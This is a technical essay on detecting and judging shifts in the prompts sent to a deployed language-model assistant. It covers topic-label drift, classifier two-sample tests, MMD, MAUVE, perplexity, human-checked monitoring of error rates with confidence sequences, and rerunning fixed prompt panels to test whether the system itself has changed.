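Topic labels are easier to act on. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, used a small GPT model to sort Microsoft Bing Copilot conversations by purpose. Between April and September 2024, simple factual lookups fell from 62% of tasks to 49%, while requests to write or edit text rose from 6% to 12%. Labelling errors tend to make such changes look smaller. Suppose a model recognises 90% of technical questions and wrongly applies the label to 5% of the others. A rise from 10% to 20% will then appear as a rise from 13.5% to 22%. Labelling is least reliable for rare categories. Levit, Ledgard and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications*, generated queries from sets of labels and then labelled the queries again. The new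 labels usually matched the originals for common emotions, but rarer ones such as curiosity tended to be relabelled "neutral".

Word-overlap measures count the short runs of words that two samples share. They are good at finding a new complaint template, but they miss similar meanings in different words, such as "cancel my contract" and "I want to leave". An embedding model avoids this problem by turning each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. However, it can miss small edits that matter, and will probably give similar lists to "Can I return it after 14 days?" and "Can I return it after 30 days?"

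Every representation discards something, so the inputs can change while the representation stays the same. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018), a study of shift detection in images, notes that such cases are easy to construct but expects them to be rare when nobody is trying to evade the detector. Using two representations, such as labels and embeddings, reduces the risk of missing a change.

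Privacy rules may determine which data can be used to detect a change. Levit and colleagues worked on a Microsoft office suite whose engineers cannot read customers' queries, the system's responses or the documents behind them. A language model inside the protected environment describes each session on 21 dimensions, such as intent, tone, output format and query length, and only these descriptions leave it. Microsoft's consumer version of Copilot has a similar arrangement. In *It's About Time*, Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues (2025) analysed 37.5 million conversations without reading any, using each one's topic, intent, country, date, time and device type. Hicke and Tomlinson published only averages over more than 200 users.

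These arrangements make some later checks impossible. A company that has kept only the labels cannot search for a topic that nobody listed. Embeddings are more flexible, but they need nearly as much protection as the text, because software can often reconstruct a short message from its embedding. A company can run the comparison inside the protected environment and release only the resulting distance.

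### The random-split baseline

Two samples from the same month are never identical, so the distance between them is above zero even when nothing has changed. Suppose a model sorts requests into 30 equally common topics, and the company compares the shares by their total variation distance:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

The distance between two samples is the smallest share of one sample's requests that would have to change topic for the two to match. Two random samples of 1,000 requests from the same month are typically about 0.10 apart, and with 10,000 requests in each, about 0.03. A distance of 0.10 between March and June therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the sample size and the number of topics.

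To get a baseline, the company splits March's requests at random into two samples, each as large as the samples it wants to compare. It computes the distance between them and repeats this a few hundred times. If the March–June distance is larger than 95% of these distances, sampling noise is an unlikely explanation. As in an A/A test of scores, each customer's requests should stay together in the same sample. *You've Changed* (2025) includes a simpler version of this check for text written by language models. It compared two halves of each model's output and found no significant difference before comparing the models with each other.

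A permutation test uses the same idea to produce a p-value. It pools the requests from both months, repeatedly splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and computes the distance between the groups each time. The p-value is the share of random splits that give a distance at least as large as the one between the actual months.

Some scores described as "chance-corrected" use a different baseline. Levit and colleagues shuffle the shares among the categories and calculate

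alignment = 1 − (actual distance) / (average distance after shuffling)

with negative results set to zero. Their measure of distance is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which compares each distribution with the average of the two and runs from 0 to 1. Suppose billing and technical questions make up 90% and 10% of requests in March, and 80% and 20% in June. The distance is 0.12. Shuffling June's shares leaves them alone half the time and swaps them the other half, for an average distance of 0.375. The alignment is therefore 0.68, which falls in the band that Levit and colleagues call "good". Yet technical questions have doubled, and with 10,000 requests from each month the change is 20 standard errors from zero. The alignment score helps to judge how large a difference is, but it cannot show whether chance produced it.

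Comparing a shift with a known difference is another way to judge its size. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) measured how far the average embedding of web documents in training collections moved over the years. The distance was hard to interpret alone, but within one collection it grew to roughly the distance between the 2013 portions of two different collections. The broadband company could compare its March–June distance with the distance between billing questions and technical ones.

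### Training a classifier to tell old prompts from new

If a classifier can tell March's prompts from June's, the two months must differ. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe the test in five steps. It is older than today's chatbots but works on any kind of data:

1. Label March's prompts 0 and June's prompts 1.
2. Shuffle them and divide them into a training set and a held-out set.
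3. Train a classifier on the training set, for example a logistic regression on the embeddings.
4. Measure its accuracy on the held-out set.
5. Compare the accuracy with 50%, the expected result of guessing when half the prompts come from each month.

If nothing has changed, the classifier's accuracy on n held-out prompts has a mean of ½ and a variance of 1/(4n). Suppose it classifies 560 of 1,000 prompts correctly, with 500 prompts from each month. The standard error is √(0.25/1,000) = 0.0158, so the accuracy is 0.06/0.0158 = 3.8 standard errors above chance. Guessing would do this well less than once in 10,000 times. The calculation assumes independent prompts, so the company should sample one prompt per customer or use clustered standard errors. It should also keep each customer's prompts entirely in the training set or entirely in the held-out set, because otherwise the classifier may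 simply recognise a reseller's standard greeting.

The accuracy also gives a minimum size for the shift. Let S be the set of prompts that the classifier assigns to June. Its accuracy is

½ · Q(S) + ½ · (1 − P(S)) = ½ + ½ · (Q(S) − P(S))

where P(S) and Q(S) are the shares of March's and June's prompts that fall in S. An accuracy of 56% means that Q(S) − P(S) = 0.12. For example, the classifier might assign 62% of June's prompts to June, but also 50% of March's. Total variation distance is the largest such difference over all possible sets, so it must be at least 0.12. Sampling error applies here too. The 95% interval for the accuracy reaches down to about 53%, which would imply a distance of at least 0.06.

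A better classifier might score above 56%, and an accuracy of 50% doesn't prove that the inputs are unchanged. Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula gives a classifier with a true accuracy of 56% a 98% chance of a significant result at the 5% level with 1,000 held-out prompts, but only a 52% chance with 200.

*Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) names two drawbacks of the classifier test. Prompts used for training cannot also be used in the test, and counting right and wrong answers ignores how confident the classifier was, so a prompt it assigns to June with 51% confidence counts as much as one it assigns with 99%. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) uses the probabilities instead, which approximates a likelihood-ratio test, the most powerful kind when both distributions are known.

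A great advantage of the classifier is that someone can read the prompts it most confidently assigns to June. They may all be about the new router, or they may all contain the word "June" or a ticket number in a format the company introduced in May. An accuracy of 99% usually comes from something like the ticket number, which the company should remove before running the test again.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

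Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, needs no training. It starts from a kernel, a function that measures how similar two embeddings a and b are. A common choice is

k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖²/σ)

which is 1 for identical embeddings and close to 0 for distant ones. The constant σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Rabanser and colleagues set it to the median distance between the points in the pooled samples. The estimate, in the form *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) gives, is

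MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 · average k(x, y)

where x and x′ are two different March prompts, and y and y′ are two different June prompts. If the months have the same distribution, a March prompt is on average as similar to a June prompt as to another from March, and the terms cancel apart from noise. Suppose the average similarity is 0.60 within March, 0.58 within June and 0.55 between the months. Then MMD² = 0.60 + 0.58 − 1.10 = 0.08.

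A value of 0.08 is hard to interpret on its own, so the company runs a permutation test. If 4 of 999 random splits of the pooled March and June inputs give at least 0.08, the p-value is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.5%. The 1 added to each count includes the actual split into March and June as one of the possible splits.

MMD compares every prompt with every other, so 2,000 prompts require about two million comparisons and 20,000 require about 200 million. Rabanser and colleagues stopped at 1,000 samples of new data for this reason. *A Scalable Nystrom-Based Kernel Two-Sample Test with Permutations* (2025) offers an approximation for larger samples. For most operators, though, the classifier test is easier to explain and gives them prompts to read.

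### Embedding clusters and MAUVE

Clustering sorts prompts into groups without a list of topics. The k-means method picks k centres among the embeddings, assigns each prompt to the nearest centre, and moves each centre to the average of its prompts. It repeats the last two steps until the groups barely change. The company should cluster the prompts from both months together, because if it clusters only March's, the program will put June's router questions into the nearest March group.

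The next step is to count how many prompts from each month fall into each cluster. A chi-squared test compares the observed counts O with the counts E expected if nothing had changed, using Σ (O − E)²/E. Suppose a cluster holds 100 of March's 1,000 prompts and 140 of June's 1,000. The expected counts for each month are 120 prompts inside the cluster and 880 outside it, so the statistic is 2 × 20²/120 + 2 × 20²/880 = 7.6. For a single comparison, anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. But testing 20 clusters gives 20 chances of a false alarm, so the Bonferroni correction divides 5% by 20 and requires a p-value below 0.25% for each cluster. This cluster's p-value is 0.6%, so its change is not significant after the correction.

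MAUVE summarises the cluster counts in one number. Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *MAUVE*, designed it to compare machine-written text with human writing, and tested it on models from the GPT-2 era. To compare prompts instead, let P and Q be the shares of March's and June's prompts in each cluster, and mix them:

R = λP + (1 − λ)Q, with λ between 0 and 1

The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(P|R) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/rᵢ) measures how badly R describes P. Each value of λ gives a point with the coordinates

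exp(−c · KL(Q|R)) and exp(−c · KL(P|R))

where c is a scaling constant. Varying λ draws a curve, and the MAUVE score is the area under it. Identical distributions score 1, and very different ones score close to 0. Take two clusters with shares of 90% and 10% in March, and 80% and 20% in June. With λ = ½, R is 85% and 15%, and the divergences are 0.009 for June and 0.011 for March. If c is 5, the point is (0.96, 0.95), near the corner that identical months would reach.

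The mixture is used because KL(Q|P) is infinite if June contains a cluster that March lacks, whereas KL(Q|R) is finite as long as R includes some of June. The score still depends on choices unrelated to customers, such as the number of clusters. *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2022) shows that too few clusters can make distributions look more alike than they are, because differences within a cluster disappear. Unchanged data can also score below 1. In Seegmiller and Preum's study of WildChat prompts, random pairs of samples averaged 0.96, while samples from different periods averaged 0.54.

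### Scoring a single prompt as unusual

The tests above compare populations of prompts, while other methods score how unusual each prompt is. These scores can miss a large shift. If many more customers start asking about routers, for example, each question may still look ordinary on its own.

Perplexity is the most common score. For a text with N tokens u₁ to u_N, it is

exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(uᵢ | u₁ … uᵢ₋₁))

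If a language model gives every token a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. Unexpected text has higher perplexity. An alternative is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an embedding z lies from the reference average μ, relative to the usual spread in each direction:

d(z) = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the reference embeddings. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) tests both scores as ways to find conversations unlike a training set, computing the Mahalanobis distance from a model's internal activations.

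Perplexity is a weak sign of shift for broadly trained models because their training data already covers most kinds of text. A question about a new router uses ordinary English and may have lower perplexity than an old question full of typing errors. Seegmiller and Preum suggest this explanation for their finding that perplexity separated shifted prompts from random samples less clearly than other measures did. *AP-OOD* (2026) reports a similar problem with a small model trained on the Pile, a broad collection of text. The chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar text had higher perplexity than a familiar one was 99% for tweets but 48% for a collection of reports, which is no better than chance. The average over five collections was 78%, compared with 68% for Mahalanobis distance.

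Perplexity may be a reasonable measure of how familiar a text is to the model. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) found that statements with low perplexity under OLMo, a model with public training data, tended to consist of phrases that are common in those data. But June's prompts may differ from March's and still be just as familiar. If the company compares the two months' perplexity distributions with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, it will find only shifts that make prompts more or less predictable.

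Low perplexity doesn't mean that the model will answer correctly, either. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) examines models that copy strings of bits. It proves, for a wide class of language models, that if a model copies arbitrarily long stretches of one sequence with complete confidence, there are other strings that it copies wrongly even though their perplexity is almost as low as possible. One reason is that perplexity is an average, so one wrong bit at the end of a very long string barely changes it. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (2022) found a rank correlation of only 0.26 between perplexity and the quality of news summaries. On a different kind of text, the correlation fell to 0.07.

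### False alarms and hidden changes

With enough data, even a trivial change is statistically significant. If Spanish goes from 30.0% to 30.2% of traffic and the company compares a million requests from each of two months, the difference is 3.1 standard errors from zero, but it is probably too small to act on. The company should decide in advance what size of change is worth investigating, and report the size of any change it finds along with the p-value.

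Inputs also change with the day of the week and the time of year, and these changes are real but mean little. Costa-Gomes and colleagues found that Copilot users talked more about programming than games on weekdays and the reverse at weekends. Relationship questions surged around Valentine's Day, and questions about some school subjects declined over the summer. *Using AI-based Learning Assistants in Higher Education* (2026) describes a study assistant that students used most on Tuesdays and least on Sundays. Random splits of March cannot reveal such variation, because both halves come from the same month. A company with a year of records can add a second baseline, the distances between earlier pairs of months. If those ranged from 0.04 to 0.09, a March–June distance of 0.07 is ordinary, even though the halves of a random split of March are only 0.02 apart.

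Repeated testing causes false alarms here, as it does with scores. A company that runs an independent 5% test every week for a year has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm. Testing 21 dimensions once at the same level would give a 66% chance if the dimensions were independent. Bonferroni's correction works when the number of tests is fixed, and Li's betting method works when the company checks constantly.

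Spam, scripts and heavy users can dominate the data. Hicke and Tomlinson looked for long openings that at least 100 conversations shared word for word. These templates made up 39% of a WildChat release with several million conversations. The most common, which set up a chatbot called Zexy for a game's chat group, appeared about 200,000 times. Another, which asks for image prompts for the program Midjourney, appeared about 146,000 times. Seegmiller and Preum print a version of the Midjourney template as a representative prompt from late in their data, so part of the shift they measured over time may come from copies of a few templates. An operator can run the test on all requests, then again on one request per customer. If the shift disappears in the second test, a few accounts probably caused it, and contacting those customers, such as a reseller, may explain it.

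In Hicke and Tomlinson's Copilot data, changes in the whole population were about three times as large as changes in individual users' habits, and new users accounted for most of the difference. Comparing only the users who were active in both months shows whether new users caused a shift. A new model can also attract new uses. In *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), the range of topics participants discussed widened markedly after OpenAI released GPT-4o. Comparing dates helps show whether the inputs or the system changed first.

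Embeddings from two different models are not comparable. If the supplier updates the embedding model in May, the classifier will separate March from June almost perfectly, even if what customers write hasn't changed. The company should run the same version on both months' text. If it has to delete old text before June, it can run the old and new versions side by side for a few weeks, so that each version has its own reference window. It should do the same when the topic-labelling model changes.

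Measures of overall change can miss a change in a small group. Suppose 2% of June's messages ask whether a medical alarm will still work over the new phone line, nobody asked this in March, and the other 98% have the same mix as before. The total variation distance is 0.02, so even the best possible classifier can tell the two months apart with only 51% accuracy, and detecting that reliably takes about 20,000 held-out prompts. MMD² is only 0.0004 (0.02²) times the squared distance between the alarm questions and the March mix. Yet a sample of 1,000 June prompts will contain about 20 alarm questions, which are easy to spot if they have their own label or cluster. The company should look at each cluster's count as well as the overall distance, and repeat the test within important groups, such as Spanish speakers or customers with medical equipment.

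## Find out whether the changed inputs do harm

If the comparison shows that June's requests clearly differ from March's, the company still has to find out how the shift affects the error rate. The broadband assistant may answer the new mix worse than the old one, just as well, or better.

### The LENS study

Seegmiller and Preum used their WildChat data to study both shift and harm, with a method they call LENS. They took the first prompt and reply from each of 479,000 English conversations and divided the conversations three ways: into 12 equal periods (which they call "months"), eight groups of users, and nine regions.

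Each test compared two fine-tuned copies of the same base model. One was trained on prompts from a different period, group or region than the test prompts, and the other, the "oracle", on prompts from the same one. For example, one test used Californian prompts to compare a model trained on prompts from Tokyo with an oracle trained on other Californian prompts. In each test, both models answered the same 100 prompts, and GPT-4o picked the better answer or declared a tie. The study covers 192 such settings and 81 fine-tuned models, made by training each of three base models (Llama 3 8B and the 7B and 14B versions of Qwen 2.5) on each of 27 training sets.

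| Split | Settings | Average MAUVE | Lost to the oracle | Beat the oracle | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 64 | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 56 | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Region | 72 | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |
| Random samples | 72 | 0.96 | not tested | not tested | not tested |

A lower MAUVE score means a larger shift, so prompts differed most between regions.

The study reports an average loss rate of 73% across shifts in time, user group and region. This is the share of head-to-head comparisons that the model trained on other data lost to the oracle, not a fall in accuracy. A model whose answers are always acceptable but slightly less thorough than the oracle's could lose every comparison. Even two equally good models that tie 16% of the time would each lose 42%. The average also combines very different results. Models trained on earlier months lost 44% of comparisons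 and won 37%, so the oracle's advantage was only 7 points, while for user groups and regions it was more than 85.

Another limitation is that the comparison measures how much better a model with matching training data would do, not whether a model got worse after its users changed. That can help a company decide whether to fine-tune again on newer prompts, but the broadband company can't use it to work out how far its score should fall between March and June.

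### Why MAUVE and the loss rates disagree

Prompts from different user groups differ less, as measured by MAUVE, than prompts from different months, yet models lost comparisons twice as often across user groups as across months. For example, prompts from Tokyo and California have a MAUVE score of 0.54, the same as the average across months, but the Tokyo model lost 77% of its comparisons on Californian prompts.

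The training sets described in the appendices explain part of this. In the time splits, the oracle trained on all months up to and including the test month. For a test on month 5, it might draw its 10,000 prompts from months 0–5, while its rival drew from months 0–2. Because the months are equal in size, about half of the oracle's prompts would come from its rival's months and only a sixth from month 5. In the other splits, all of the oracle's prompts came from the target group and none of its rival's did. The time splits therefore compared much more similar training sets, so one would expect a small difference in results.

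Templates may have helped the oracle too. Seegmiller and Preum removed only exact duplicates, so copies of a template with different details could end up in both the training and test sets. In a sample of prompts they read by hand, one template asking for a very short reply to a chat message came up several times among high-volume users. But templates alone can't explain the result. Suppose the oracle wins on every templated prompt, and on other prompts the two models tie 10% of the time and split the remaining wins equally. For the other model to win only 2% overall, about 96% of the prompts would have to be templated. Hicke and Tomlinson found templates in 39% of a larger WildChat release.

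Other explanations are also weak. Both models in each comparison were trained on the same number of prompts, though the regional models had only 5,000 each and the others had 10,000. The study tested each pair of groups in both directions. If one group's data had produced a generally better model, perhaps because its users got replies from a stronger OpenAI model, that model would have won on the other group's prompts as well. GPT-4o was the only grader and may have favoured, say, whichever answer came first, but that bias would have affected the time splits too.

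Much of the gap therefore remains unexplained, and I would not rely on the 88% until someone repeats the study with a few more checks.

A replication should keep each user's prompts together in either the training set or the test set, remove near-duplicates, and have people grade some of the answers. It also needs a control in which two models train on separate random samples from the same group. The study has such a baseline for MAUVE but not for the loss rates. The regional results also need a better language filter, since one of the prompts chosen to represent Paris is in French.

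### From small models to frontier models

The LENS models are small, and each was trained to follow instructions on at most 10,000 examples. A frontier assistant is trained on far more data, written by and for many kinds of people, so a shift from one group of users to another should affect it less. Size made no visible difference within the study, where the 14B model lost 45% of its time comparisons and the 7B model from the same family lost 44%. But both are small by current standards, and the larger model was also compared with a larger oracle.

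Other recent evidence is mixed. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) proposes, based on pretraining experiments, that language models are highly resistant to covariate shift and that the damage comes from data in which the link between input and correct output is wrong. This hypothesis is about what to include in training data, and some of the experiments used a model with only 330 million parameters. By contrast, Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), cited by Seegmiller and Preum, found that reading comprehension could fall by up to 70% as passages diverged from the versions in the pretraining data.

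*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) is closer to commercial use. It concerns probes, small classifiers that take a language model's internal activations as input. Its review of earlier work notes that large-scale pretraining has generally made models more robust, but that very long inputs and conversations with many turns remain difficult. The probes also performed poorly under these two changes.

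A reasonable guess is that a frontier model will cope with new topics and phrasings in short requests, and that longer documents and conversations carry more risk. But when the right answers change, as they do under a new refund policy, even an excellent model cannot know the new answers unless somebody supplies the policy.

### The same amount of shift can help or harm

Suppose the right answers, the system and the grader all stay the same, and let e(x) be the error rate on inputs of type x. When the mix of inputs changes from p to q, the error rate changes by

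Σ (q(x) − p(x)) · e(x)

Measures such as total variation distance use p and q but not e. Suppose the broadband assistant's error rate is 5% on billing questions, 5% on delivery questions and 25% on technical questions. If a fifth of all traffic moves from billing to technical questions, the overall error rate rises by 4 points. If a fifth moves from technical to billing questions, it falls by 4 points, and if a fifth moves from billing to delivery questions, it stays the same. The total variation distance is 0.20 in all three cases.

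In *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, Cao (2026) reports that a model that predicted people's incomes from census data had an error rate of 17.1% in California. The inputs from Washington, DC and South Dakota differed from California's by similar amounts, but the error rate fell to 14.9% in DC and rose to 27.8% in South Dakota. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a study of models that make predictions from tables, also found shifts that did no harm and proposed estimating the change in accuracy directly.

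People can't reliably tell whether a change to the inputs will do harm by looking at them. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) altered images of handwritten digits before giving them to a network trained on clean ones. Moving the digit within the image hurt the network's performance more than any other change they tried, even though it looks the mildest to a person.

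A distance can still be used to calculate the most harm a shift could do. If the total variation distance is 0.02, the error rate can rise by at most 2 percentage points, provided that only the mix of inputs has changed and the distance captures every difference that matters. A distance between topic shares usually misses some of them. For example, June's technical questions may come from less experienced customers who describe their faults more vaguely, so the error rate within that topic could rise. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) shows that the usual adjustments for shift correct only for observed differences. Its method assumes a strength for the unobserved ones and calculates how bad performance could be.

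### Watch the error rate itself

The company therefore has to grade answers to current requests. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a monitor that ignores harmless shifts and allows constant checking. It tests the hypothesis

current error rate ≤ reference error rate + tolerance

The tolerance is the largest increase in the error rate that the company is willing to ignore. If it receives 10,000 requests a month, each extra percentage point of error means 100 more bad answers a month, and the company can weigh the harm they do against the effort of an investigation.

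The monitor works as follows:

1. Grade a random sample from the reference window and calculate an upper limit, U, on the reference error rate.
2. Grade randomly chosen answers as new requests arrive.
3. After each grade, calculate a lower limit, L, on the current error rate.
4. Raise an alarm if L is greater than U plus the tolerance.

If U has a 2.5% chance of being too low and L has a 2.5% chance of ever being too high, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the monitor runs.

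A small reference sample makes the monitor less sensitive. With 20 errors in 200 answers from March, U is about 15%. A tolerance of 5 points then puts the alarm level at 20%, twice the measured error rate. With 100 errors in 1,000 answers, U is about 12% and the alarm level is 17%. Grading more of March's answers takes extra work only once and improves every later check.

The lower limits form a confidence sequence, which means that they are all correct at once with a stated probability. One way to get them is the betting method that Li uses to monitor graders. Suppose the hypothesis is that the error rate is at most 15%. An imaginary gambler starts with a bankroll of 1 and bets on errors. Each wrong answer multiplies the bankroll by 1.34, and each acceptable one multiplies it by 0.94. If the error rate is exactly 15%, the average multiplier is

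0.15 × 1.34 + 0.85 × 0.94 = 1

so the bets are fair and the bankroll is a martingale. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, so if it does, the company can reject the hypothesis. Repeating the calculation for other error rates gives L, the lowest rate that the bets have not yet ruled out.

This bankroll takes about 330 graded answers to reach 20 if the true error rate is 20%, and about 70 if it is 30%. These bets are sized for a rise to 20%, and larger bets would detect a rise to 30% sooner. A company that doesn't know how large a rise to expect can divide the starting bankroll among bets of several sizes.

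A long period with few errors can delay the alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas's monitor tests the average error rate since monitoring began. If the rate is 10% for 1,000 answers and then jumps to 20%, the average takes another 1,000 answers to reach 15%. The gambler's alarm is also delayed, because the gambler loses nearly all of the bankroll during the good period. One of Cao's monitors avoids this by topping the bankroll up to 1 before each bet.

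Topping up makes false alarms more likely, so the company needs a higher alarm level. With a level of A, the chance of a false alarm within the first m graded answers is at most m/A, so a level of 10,000 keeps that chance to at most 10% over the first 1,000 answers. At that level, it takes about 1,000 graded answers to detect a rise in the error rate to 20%, and about 200 to detect a rise to 30%. The broadband company grades 200 answers a month, so it would need about five months to detect a rise to 20%, which is double its usual error rate.

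Small groups of requests need their own monitors with a lower tolerance. If questions about medical alarms make up 2% of requests and the assistant gets every one wrong, the overall error rate rises by at most 2 points, which is within the overall monitor's tolerance. An alert from a monitor also doesn't identify the cause, which may be a change in the system rather than in its inputs.

### Monitoring without labels

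Grading is slow, so estimating errors from the inputs alone would save time. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) train a second model to predict which inputs the main model will get wrong. They use graded reference data to choose the threshold above which the second model flags an input, then monitor the share of flagged inputs.

Suppose this model flags 12% of March's requests. Grading shows that the assistant answered a third of the flagged requests correctly, so false flags make up 4% of all requests. In June the model flags 20%. If false flags are still at most 4% of all requests, the assistant is answering at least 16% of requests incorrectly.

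The method depends on that condition. Questions about the new router may look difficult to the second model even though the assistant answers them well. False flags could then rise to 12% of requests while real errors stay at 8%, and the method would raise a false alarm. Amoukou and colleagues found that false flags increased only slightly in realistic tests, but checking this for June requires grading some of June's answers. Like any check on inputs alone, the method also misses changes in which answers are correct.

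In their most realistic test, they trained an income classifier for each US state on 2014 data and applied it to the other states and Puerto Rico over five years. The monitor detected 48% of the harmful shifts, and about 2% of its alarms were false. A simpler version, which averaged the predicted errors instead of counting flags, detected only 1%. These classifiers used tabular data, and a language model's errors may be harder to predict from its prompts. The absence of an alarm is therefore weak evidence that no harmful shift has occurred, but an alarm is a good reason to start grading outputs.

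### Use the inputs to decide when to grade

In Cao's method, a shift in the inputs can trigger more grading, but only the grades can raise an alarm.

Suppose a company grades one request in every 100. If the error rate rises just after it has graded one, the next 99 requests bring no new information. Cao proves that no rule based only on past grades can avoid this kind of wait. In the worst case, the number of requests between the change and the alarm is at least roughly

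(log A)/h + 1/b

b is the share of requests that the company can afford to grade while nothing is wrong, and h measures how much evidence each graded answer provides on average. In the betting example, the first term is the roughly 1,000 answers needed to detect a rise to 20%. The second term is the wait, 100 requests if b is 1%. A shift in the inputs can trigger grading during the wait, and Cao shows that this removes the second term in a simplified model.

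For a busy service, the wait between graded requests hardly matters. The broadband company grades one request in 50, and 50 requests arrive in less than four hours. It gains much more by grading every answer once it has a reason for suspicion, because it can then collect 1,000 grades in three days instead of five months.

The extra grading can be expensive. In Cao's experiments, the method requested nearly every label during harmless shifts, because the inputs continued to look different from the reference data. A company could limit this cost by updating the reference window once the grades show that a shift is harmless. It should also always grade a small random sample, since errors can rise without any change in the inputs. Cao's hybrid method reserves part of the budget for this.

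### Correct a cheap grader with a few human labels

A language model can grade thousands of conversations, but it makes mistakes. Prediction-powered inference uses a small set of human labels to estimate those mistakes and correct for them. Suppose the company's grader flags 12% of 10,000 conversations as containing a bad answer. People then check another 400, chosen at random. The grader flags 44 of them, or 11%, while people flag 60, or 15%. The grader's rate is 4 points too low on this sample, so the corrected estimate is

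12% + (15% − 11%) = 16%

The gain in precision depends on how often the grader and the people agree. Suppose the grader and the people both flag 36 of the 400 conversations, the people alone flag 24 and the grader alone flags 8. The corrected estimate then has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 1.8 for the 400 human labels alone. To get the same precision without the grader, the company would need about 620 human labels.

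The 400 conversations must be a random sample, not the ones customers complained about. The company also needs new labels in June, because the new router may have changed how often the grader makes mistakes.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines this correction with Podkopaev and Ramdas's monitor. The limit on false alarms holds even if the grader is poor. The method also uses earlier data to adjust the grader's weight. A grader whose verdicts are unrelated to people's gets a weight of zero, which leaves only the human labels.

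The test used a small Qwen model that answered questions from several benchmarks. Each step provided one answer with a human label and 15 without. From step 200 the test included harder questions, and by step 280 the average error rate since the start had passed the permitted level. The new monitor raised an alarm at about step 500, so it needed about 30 fewer human labels than a monitor that used only those labels, which raised an alarm at about step 530. With GPT-4.1 as the grader, the new monitor's alarm came at about step 450. A good grader therefore speeds up detection, but most of the evidence still has to come from human labels.

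*Noisy but Valid* (2026) instead estimates how often the grader flags bad answers and how often it flags good ones. In the example, it flags 36 of 60 bad answers (60%) and 8 of 340 good ones (2.4%). If the true error rate is e, the grader should flag 0.60e + 0.024(1 − e) of all conversations. Setting this equal to 12% gives an error rate of about 17%, close to the 16% above. This approach also shows what kind of mistake the grader makes.

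*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tests what happens when several model graders share the same faults. In one simulation, all the graders became misleading on the same 8% of cases. The estimates remained valid because people checked a random selection of cases, and the bad graders only increased the number of human labels needed. Because graders can share faults, adding more of them does not replace human checks.

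### Monitoring in practice

Companies may lack the basic data that these methods require. For NIST's report on monitoring, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) collected comments from more than 200 workshop participants and excerpts from 87 papers. Participants described a shortage of reliable correct answers to compare outputs with. According to the papers, labels often arrive late, cost a lot or never become available. Some participants asked whether anyone had established a performance baseline. Others wanted thresholds that would trigger a review, and said it was unclear what to do after detecting an anomaly.

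Some of these problems have partial solutions. Random human checks can supply correct answers for a small sample, and a tolerance provides a threshold. Participants also asked how often to monitor, which matters less with a confidence sequence. Rao and colleagues list how to balance automated and human checking as another open question. The calculations above can give the number of human labels needed for a given precision, but the company still has to decide how much precision is worth paying for.

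The NIST report is better evidence of which problems practitioners face than of how common those problems are. Two reviewers sorted comments from its April and May 2025 workshops by theme, but the report doesn't estimate what share of companies have a baseline or what share grade random samples. Its literature search ended in June 2025, so it doesn't cover the 2026 work on prediction-powered monitoring and scarce labels.

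## Test whether the system has changed, using fixed prompts

If the error rate has risen, the broadband company needs to know whether its customers' requests or its own system changed. It can test the system by rerunning the prompts it used in March. A set of prompts that is kept unchanged and run repeatedly is called a fixed panel. Changes in customers' requests don't affect the panel's score, so if the score falls by more than chance would explain, either the system or the scoring has changed. The company can check whether the scoring changed by regrading the stored March answers with June's grader.

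All outside input to the system has to stay fixed, including attached documents, tool results and any date in the prompt. The questions also need correct answers that don't change, so a question about restarting a router is suitable, but one about the refund period isn't, because the company may revise it. The test should, however, use the company's own components as they currently run. If the panel includes a saved copy of March's system prompt, for example, the test won't detect that an edit in May made the assistant worse.

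### The dispute over GPT-4 and prime numbers

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) started a well-known dispute with *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, in which they sent the same prompts to the March and June versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. One set of prompts asked whether each of 500 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4% (Scientific American, *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*), while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8% (Fortune, 2023). Some users who already thought GPT-4 was getting worse took this as proof.

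But all 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answers "yes" would score 100% and one that always answers "no" would score 0%, although neither can recognise a prime. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, therefore tested 500 composite numbers, which are products of smaller numbers. They found that GPT-4 had switched its default guess, from almost always answering "prime" in March to almost always answering "composite" in June.

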